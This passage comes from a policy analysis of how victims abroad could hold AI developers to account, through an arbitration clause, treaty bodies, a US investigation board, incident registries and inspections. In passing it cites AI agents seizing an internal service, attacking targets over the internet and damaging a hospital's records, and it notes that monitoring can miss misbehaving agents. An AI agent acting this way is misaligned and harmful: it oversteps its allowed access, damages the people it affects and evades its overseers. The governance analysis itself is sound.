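> 3. *Evidence.* An expert appointed by the arbitrators may read the logs and run the model on the developer's premises. If the developer refuses without good reason, the arbitrators may treat the disputed fact as proved.
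> 4. *Remedies.* The arbitrators may order the developer to correct a breach by a fixed date, compensate the owner, and pay €250,000 for each day it is late. The developer will keep €50 million on deposit in the Netherlands to pay awards.

**Who could claim.** The Accord worked because the unions were parties to it, had money and lawyers, and did not depend on the brands to survive. AI has no obvious equivalent to these unions. METR and Apollo Research have the expertise, but they need developers' goodwill for their other work. The foundation would therefore need its own income, perhaps from a fee on all signatories like the one that paid for the Accord. Non-signatories, such as a hospital in Lisbon, could also claim, because Dutch law lets a contract give rights to outsiders who accept them.

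**What would count as a breach.** Dunning thinks arbitration can handle public-interest disputes if the parties can express their duties in "sufficiently certain contractual language". A promise to keep risk low would be too vague, but a promise to stop testing until an inspector approves would be certain enough. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July 2026, two days after it found agents in control of an internal service. Under the illustrative clause, it would have needed an inspector's approval first, and arbitrators could have established a breach from the dates OpenAI itself published.

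The notice duty would have worked less well. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day or so of noticing suspicious activity, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Developers that are slow to discover incidents benefit if the duty starts only at discovery, so a better clause would also set a standard for monitoring. The inspector could test a developer's monitoring by staging a harmless break-in and timing how long the developer takes to notice.

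If each side hires its own expert, the arbitrators have to choose between two paid opinions about a technology they may not understand. Under the illustrative clause, the arbitrators would appoint the expert instead, and they could exclude anyone who recently had a contract with the developer. JAMS, an American arbitration company, already has rules for disputes about AI systems. Under those rules, experts inspect a model in a secure environment that its owner provides, and they can't remove anything from it. The illustrative clause makes an exception for good reason, which would cover a developer whose government had forbidden the inspection.

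**What the arbitrators could order.** Courts enforce awards of money more readily than orders to run a laboratory differently, so the clause sets a daily payment for missing the deadline. The deposit makes collection simpler still. If the contract required the bank to pay on presentation of a final award, the winner might not need an American court. Where one agent had damaged hundreds of systems, the arbitrators could fix a total sum first and let those affected draw on it later, as the unions suggested in the Accord cases. The arbitrators in those cases had asked for arguments on how to calculate compensation, but the cases settled before they chose a method.

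**What would make a developer sign.** The brands signed after journalists photographed their labels in the rubble and about 900,000 people signed a petition. They also knew their competitors were accepting the same costs. Dunning describes an earlier example from shipping. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 119,000 tonnes of oil off England in 1967, tanker owners agreed by contract to pay for cleaning up spills, probably in part to avoid stricter regulation. The scheme covered half of the world's tanker tonnage in 1969 and 99 percent by 1972. Companies hiring tankers helped it grow by making membership a term of their contracts.

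Buyers of AI could do the same. Suppose public agencies and hospitals in several countries agree to buy only from signatories, and this business earns a developer €40 million a year in profit. Keeping the promises costs the developer €3 million a year, and a breach would cost it €100 million on average. It gains by signing as long as it expects less than a 37 percent chance of a breach each year. A developer that expects a higher chance will stay out, so a refusal to sign would give buyers some evidence that the developer expects to break its promises.

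They would not learn much if American developers refused for the same reason that American brands did. The contract could state that signing creates no duties enforceable outside arbitration, but an American judge might not enforce that term against someone who never signed the contract. Developers' lawyers would probably want a statute limiting such claims before advising them to sign.

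## Proposals for an international body and the powers each would have

Arbitration applies only to developers that agree to it. Governments could instead create a body by treaty and use their own laws to make developers cooperate. In 2026 politicians, scientists and AI companies called for some kind of international body, and scholars had already published detailed designs.

Suppose again that an American developer's AI agent has damaged records at a hospital in Lisbon. The hospital's lawyers would want to know who could bring a case, what evidence the body could demand, whether its findings would bind anyone, and what would happen if the developer refused to cooperate.

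### The political proposals of 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability.

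The frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government is not binding and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, 2026). Its signatories did not specify what "verification" means, which could be anything from publishing test methods to inspecting laboratories. Convening states to discuss a dangerous model is also a different task from deciding who damaged a hospital's records. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed, so the signatories had direct authority over almost none of the leading developers.

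On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with strong hacking abilities, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story. The body would also keep a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Developers would at first keep such models on machines with no connection to outside networks. If that separation had held, it would have prevented the July attacks at OpenAI and the British institute, because the agents in both attacks reached their targets over the internet.

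President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together by video on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, industry-wide accountability, and a system for sharing information and early warnings. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

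cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan joined the meeting. NTV does not list their countries as signatories of the safety declaration, although American companies signed it.

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a body that OpenAI suggested in May. The United States would lead it, with China as a member, and it would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders that the world needed "an international forum for discussion" with accepted testing standards and impartial analysis, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported. An American-led body might get evidence from American developers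 more easily than any other body could, but a foreign victim would have to trust the developer's home state to lead the inquiry.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is further along, since governments have signed its founding agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that 29 countries signed on 16 July. No G7 or EU country was among them, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. By November it had 38 founding members, and China became the first of them to approve the agreement, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. Russia, one of the original 29, has since accepted it. Klerk.ru, a Russian business news site, gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, though this may apply only to the Russian decree.

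China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls the organisation independent, but China will manage its operations for now, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The organisation's announced work is mostly to help poorer countries obtain and use AI. Treaties that create organisations often say how members will settle disputes over the treaty itself, but such a clause would not let anyone decide whether a developer had harmed a hospital. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), written by an outside lawyer and published eight days after the signing, argued that the organisation should monitor compliance, resolve disputes and make binding decisions. Governments would have to agree to this design.

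Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 includes the governments such a compact needs, among them the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force. A compact agreed there would therefore probably be a political promise unless members also signed a treaty.

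The White House accord of September 2026 has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed it, and the US government backs it. But Reuters reported that its safety measures are voluntary and that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. If a company broke its promise, Washington could still retaliate using its other powers, as it did with its export order in June. A broken public promise might also count as deception under American consumer law. Either response would depend on American officials, over whom a victim in Portugal would have little influence.

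### Certifying countries and leaving companies to them

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would assess countries rather than companies. Member states would agree on minimum safety standards and write them into national law. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them, and certify those that passed. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

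One model for this is the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering. It assesses countries on 11 outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. For AI, the standards could require a national licence to train any model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

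Under this design, the organisation would judge whether the United States regulated its developers properly. It would not give the hospital a ruling, and a single incident would matter only as evidence of a wider failure. The organisation would inspect a company only if the state with authority over that company asked. Trager and colleagues propose these inspections as a service to countries that cannot afford their own regulator. They also consider making them a condition of trade, but warn that this would be controversial and could make certification less attractive.

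The trade sanction works only if importers turn away products they want. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a country should lose its own certificate if it does not apply the restrictions. Suppose a member would lose €5 billion a year by giving up American AI products, and €8 billion a year if the other members cut it off. It would enforce a ban on American products, because leaving would cost more. Then suppose the European Union, which accounts for half of that €8 billion, leaves the agreement. If the country stays, it has to give up both American and European trade, at a cost of €9 billion a year. If it follows the EU out, it loses only the €4 billion from the remaining members. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few large markets could start a cascade of departures like this.

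Customs officers can also stop a shipment of robots more easily than a model that people use over the internet. The threat should work best against a country that wants to export AI and whose products have good substitutes. It would be much weaker against the United States, for the same reason that the European Commission would find it hard to ban a model that European companies rely on.

### An adjudicator that reports to a political council

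*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to proposing a court. In a framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, states first agree on general aims and leave the detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The paper proposes starting with a protocol on catastrophic risks from AI, with different rules for four levels of risk. Systems at the lowest level would face no international rules, and those at the next would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems at the third level, and nobody could build those at the highest until better safety measures existed.

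An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and a political council would decide on sanctions. A separate adjudicator would hear disputes between member states, so Portugal could bring a case against the United States over the hospital if both had joined. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify whether the hospital could bring one itself. The adjudicator would also take cases from places without adequate laws of their own, such as liability rules.

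They also do not specify whether the adjudicator could order anyone to produce documents. It would probably get its evidence from the agency, which could monitor companies as well as governments. Member states would have to "fully cooperate" with verification, so a government that shielded its developer would break the treaty regardless of what the missing records contained.

The adjudicator would send its findings to the council and recommend a remedy or penalty. The council would decide only how to respond to the findings, which improves on the ICAO Council's handling of MH17, where government delegates decided whether Russia was responsible. But if the council can ignore the findings, they are only advisory in practice. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not set the council's voting rules, and if the United States or China could veto sanctions, a finding against either would probably have no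 further effect.

The adjudicator would also have to decide when a risk is "unacceptable", much as METR had to decide what Anthropic meant by "low". Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest borrowing limits from other industries, such as the typical requirement that nuclear plants keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. They concede that methods for measuring an AI system's risk are still at an early stage. They propose that where scientists disagree, regulators use the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range, which in practice puts much of the burden of proof on the developer.

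### A treaty with the power to pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty. Training a model with more than a certain amount of computation would require strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

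The audits would cover every model above the threshold, so nobody would need to file a complaint. This would help prevent incidents, but a pause would not establish who damaged the hospital's records or pay for repairing them. The threshold is also hard to set. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it anywhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build an equally capable model with less computation. One proposal would therefore have states review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers would revise it every couple of months.

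A thorough audit requires access to a model's internal workings, and Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may get this access only to models from their own jurisdiction. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results. If an American model harmed people in Portugal, for example, Portugal would have to rely on an American audit. The treaty would also need to prohibit requests like the one Washington made in September 2026 to withhold models from the British institute.

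The review also describes an unresolved disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would persuade them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with its help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one of the proposed treaties, think the developer should have to show that the model is safe. A network of institutes could work under either rule, but it would pause development far less often if it had to prove danger from evidence the developer controlled.

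### An American board with subpoena power

The United States would not need a treaty to create an investigator that can compel evidence. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposed one in *The Guardian* in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their plan for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR.

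Arnold and Llerena would let the board open an investigation only after defined events, and would limit each investigation to the incident in question. The law could protect some confidential information, and give one agency priority so that developers did not face several inquiries at once. Unlike METR at OpenAI, the board could presumably ask an American court to enforce a subpoena that a developer ignored, as other federal agencies do.

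A foreign inquiry would benefit only if the board's founding law allowed the board to share the evidence it collected. A strict confidentiality rule could prevent it from sending a developer's logs to Portuguese investigators, even when the victims were Portuguese. Congress would have to address sharing expressly, and American securities law offers a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission may use its own powers to gather evidence for a foreign securities regulator, even if the conduct would not have broken American law. It must consider whether the foreign regulator has agreed to help in return and whether assisting would harm the American public interest.

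An AI board with the same power could question a Californian developer on behalf of Portuguese investigators. In return, Portugal could share Portuguese victims' records, which the board would often need for its own investigation.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "not specified" means a proposal's text gives no answer, and "not reported" means official summaries and news accounts don't mention one.

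| Proposal | Who could bring a case | What evidence it could demand | Whether findings would bind | What would follow refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Not specified | Not specified, though evaluators should have "sufficient access" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scientists' letter | Not reported | Incident reports for a registry | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's US-led body | Not reported | Not reported, though members would share information | Not reported | Not reported |
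| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Paris declaration | Not reported | Not reported, though signatories promise to share warnings | Not reported | No sanctions announced |
| Manchester Compact | Open until negotiations in 2027 | Some disclosure of risks and incidents | Open | Open |
| White House accord | Not reported | Not reported | Commitments are voluntary | No formal enforcement |
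| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | The organisation would review countries itself | Information on national regulation, and company inspections if the home state asks | Through members' trade laws | Loss of certification, then trade restrictions |
| Framework Convention's adjudicator (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Member states, with others not specified | Not specified, though states must cooperate with verification | As recommendations to the council | Council could apply sanctions |
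| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audits would apply above a computing threshold | Audits of models, security and management | Institutes could pause development | A pause, if the risk was unacceptable |
| American investigation board | Defined events would open an investigation | Documents, testimony and AI systems | Not reported | Courts could enforce a subpoena |

Among the detailed designs, only the Framework Convention clearly lets one country accuse another over a particular incident, and only the American board would clearly have the power to make a developer hand over records after an incident. A victim abroad needs both, but no proposal in the table clearly provides both.

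### Why the UN's scientific panel does not decide cases

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body whose 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives. They review existing research and summarize it in an annual report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

The phrase echoes the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Maas and Villalobos (2023) explain in *International AI Institutions* that bodies of this kind try to give governments a shared understanding of a problem without telling them how to respond. The paper sorts proposed AI institutions into seven models and treats building scientific consensus separately from enforcing standards.

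A scientific panel looks for patterns across many published studies, but a judge has to establish what one agent did in a particular incident, mostly from unpublished records. The UN panel has no procedure for notifying an accused developer, hearing its answer or ordering it to preserve logs. The logs might no longer exist by the time of the panel's next annual report. The panel also needs to be credible to governments that disagree about AI, and ruling against an American or Chinese company could damage its credibility with some of them.

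The UN panel can still help whoever decides a dispute. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on IPCC reports when it upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. The judges applied the scientists' general findings to one defendant. The UN panel could similarly report how often monitoring systems miss a misbehaving agent, and a tribunal could use that figure to assess a developer's claim that it had noticed nothing.

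Even that work may be harder than climate science. Maas and Villalobos cite Bak-Coleman and others, who warn that researchers studying digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. An advisory panel with no power over companies has to rely on what developers choose to publish.

### Whether the United States and China would consent

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have shown little interest in each other's plans. Neither signed the September call, and the United States has stayed out of China's organisation. Trager and colleagues point out that the major powers had similar interests in nuclear safety and aviation, which made the agencies in those fields easier to run. With AI, a government might use international inspections to learn about a rival's best companies. The nuclear precedent is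 also limited, because the nuclear powers designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's strict inspections to apply only to states without nuclear weapons.

Supporters reply that the US and China have agreed on AI before. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which both countries, 26 others and the EU recognised serious risks from AI and the need to work together on them. The Business Times reports that the two governments announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September 2026. These are reasons to expect more talks, but neither the declaration nor the announcement required either government to hand over evidence or accept anyone's judgment.

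A smaller group of states could start without the countries that decline to join. Trager and colleagues think that like-minded states could agree on rules faster and would trust each other with more information, though other countries might see the rules as less legitimate. The group could also deal with developers directly. Four American companies signed the Paris declaration without their government, and buyers could ask them to accept an arbitration clause as well. The US government could still tell a company to withhold evidence, but member governments could then take up the refusal with it directly.

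Trager and colleagues also note that some useful international bodies began without a treaty, such as ICANN, the private nonprofit that manages the internet's domain name system, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections. These examples are encouraging for a body that would set standards or observe tests, but less so for one that would judge states, because no state has to accept the ruling of a body it never agreed to obey.

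The objection therefore nearly rules out a world court for AI in the next few years. It is much weaker against a group of governments that agrees on its own procedure first and lets others join later.

### Whether a weak body would give false assurance

A registry that only collects reports can mislead people about which developers are safe. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year, and one reports 90 while the other reports 10. Readers of the registry will think the more honest developer is nine times as dangerous, and other developers will learn to report less.

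Certificates carry a similar risk, because customers may take a country's certificate as a guarantee of its developers' products. A country can pass an inspection of its laws and still have a careless developer. Testing individual models would not entirely solve this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view in 2024 that evaluations could not provide confident assurances that a system is safe.

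Defenders of modest institutions answer that openness can change behaviour without sanctions. *Should AI Be Organized?* credits the near-universal adoption of ICAO's aviation standards to a rule that a state departing from a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs. The comparison has a weakness, because airlines cannot easily hide a crash, whereas OpenAI kept quiet about the hijacked German-language wiki until Reuters reported it.

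A registry can partly correct for underreporting even if it cannot search anyone's files. Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents, and victims and outside researchers separately report 40 involving the same developer. If 30 of those 40 also appear in the developer's reports, it seems to be reporting about three-quarters of its incidents, so the true total would be around 60 divided by 0.75, or 80. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

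The method assumes that the two sets of reports are independent. If developers mostly reported incidents that victims had already noticed, the estimate would be too low. But the registry could still publish it beside the raw count, so that a developer that reported honestly would no longer look worse than one that stayed silent. The danger of false assurance is a good reason to be careful about what a weak body certifies, but a registry is still better than none, because without it people would judge developers from press reports and the companies' own statements, which are less complete.

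### Whether inspections would expose secrets

Inspectors might learn how a company trains its models, and hackers might steal whatever the inspectors store. Trager and colleagues give the example of a developer that discovers how to make computing ten times as efficient and would have strong reasons to hide the discovery from competitors and rival governments. They add that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to learn technological secrets.

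The paper's main proposal is to let each country inspect its own developers. This protects the secrets but leaves a foreign victim no better off, since the developer's home state decides what anyone else may know. The arrangement also suits large developers, and two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, although the paper does not speak for their employers.

The IAEA's experience suggests another answer. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to use information from national intelligence services. It limited that information to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. A government could also brief only the director general and a handful of others. Allison Carnegie, one of Trager's co-authors, has argued with Austin Carson that these precautions led states to share more. Even so, Trager and colleagues expect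 states with frontier developers to withhold some information that would benefit the public.

How serious the problem is depends on the question the body must answer. To license a new model, a regulator may need to know a lot about how the developer trained it. To decide the hospital's case, investigators would mainly need the agent's logs, monitoring alerts and staff messages. Some of this would be confidential, but little of it would help a competitor build a better model. Arnold and Llerena's limits suit this kind of inquiry, because an investigator confined to one incident has no reason to ask for a developer's training methods unless they bear on the cause.
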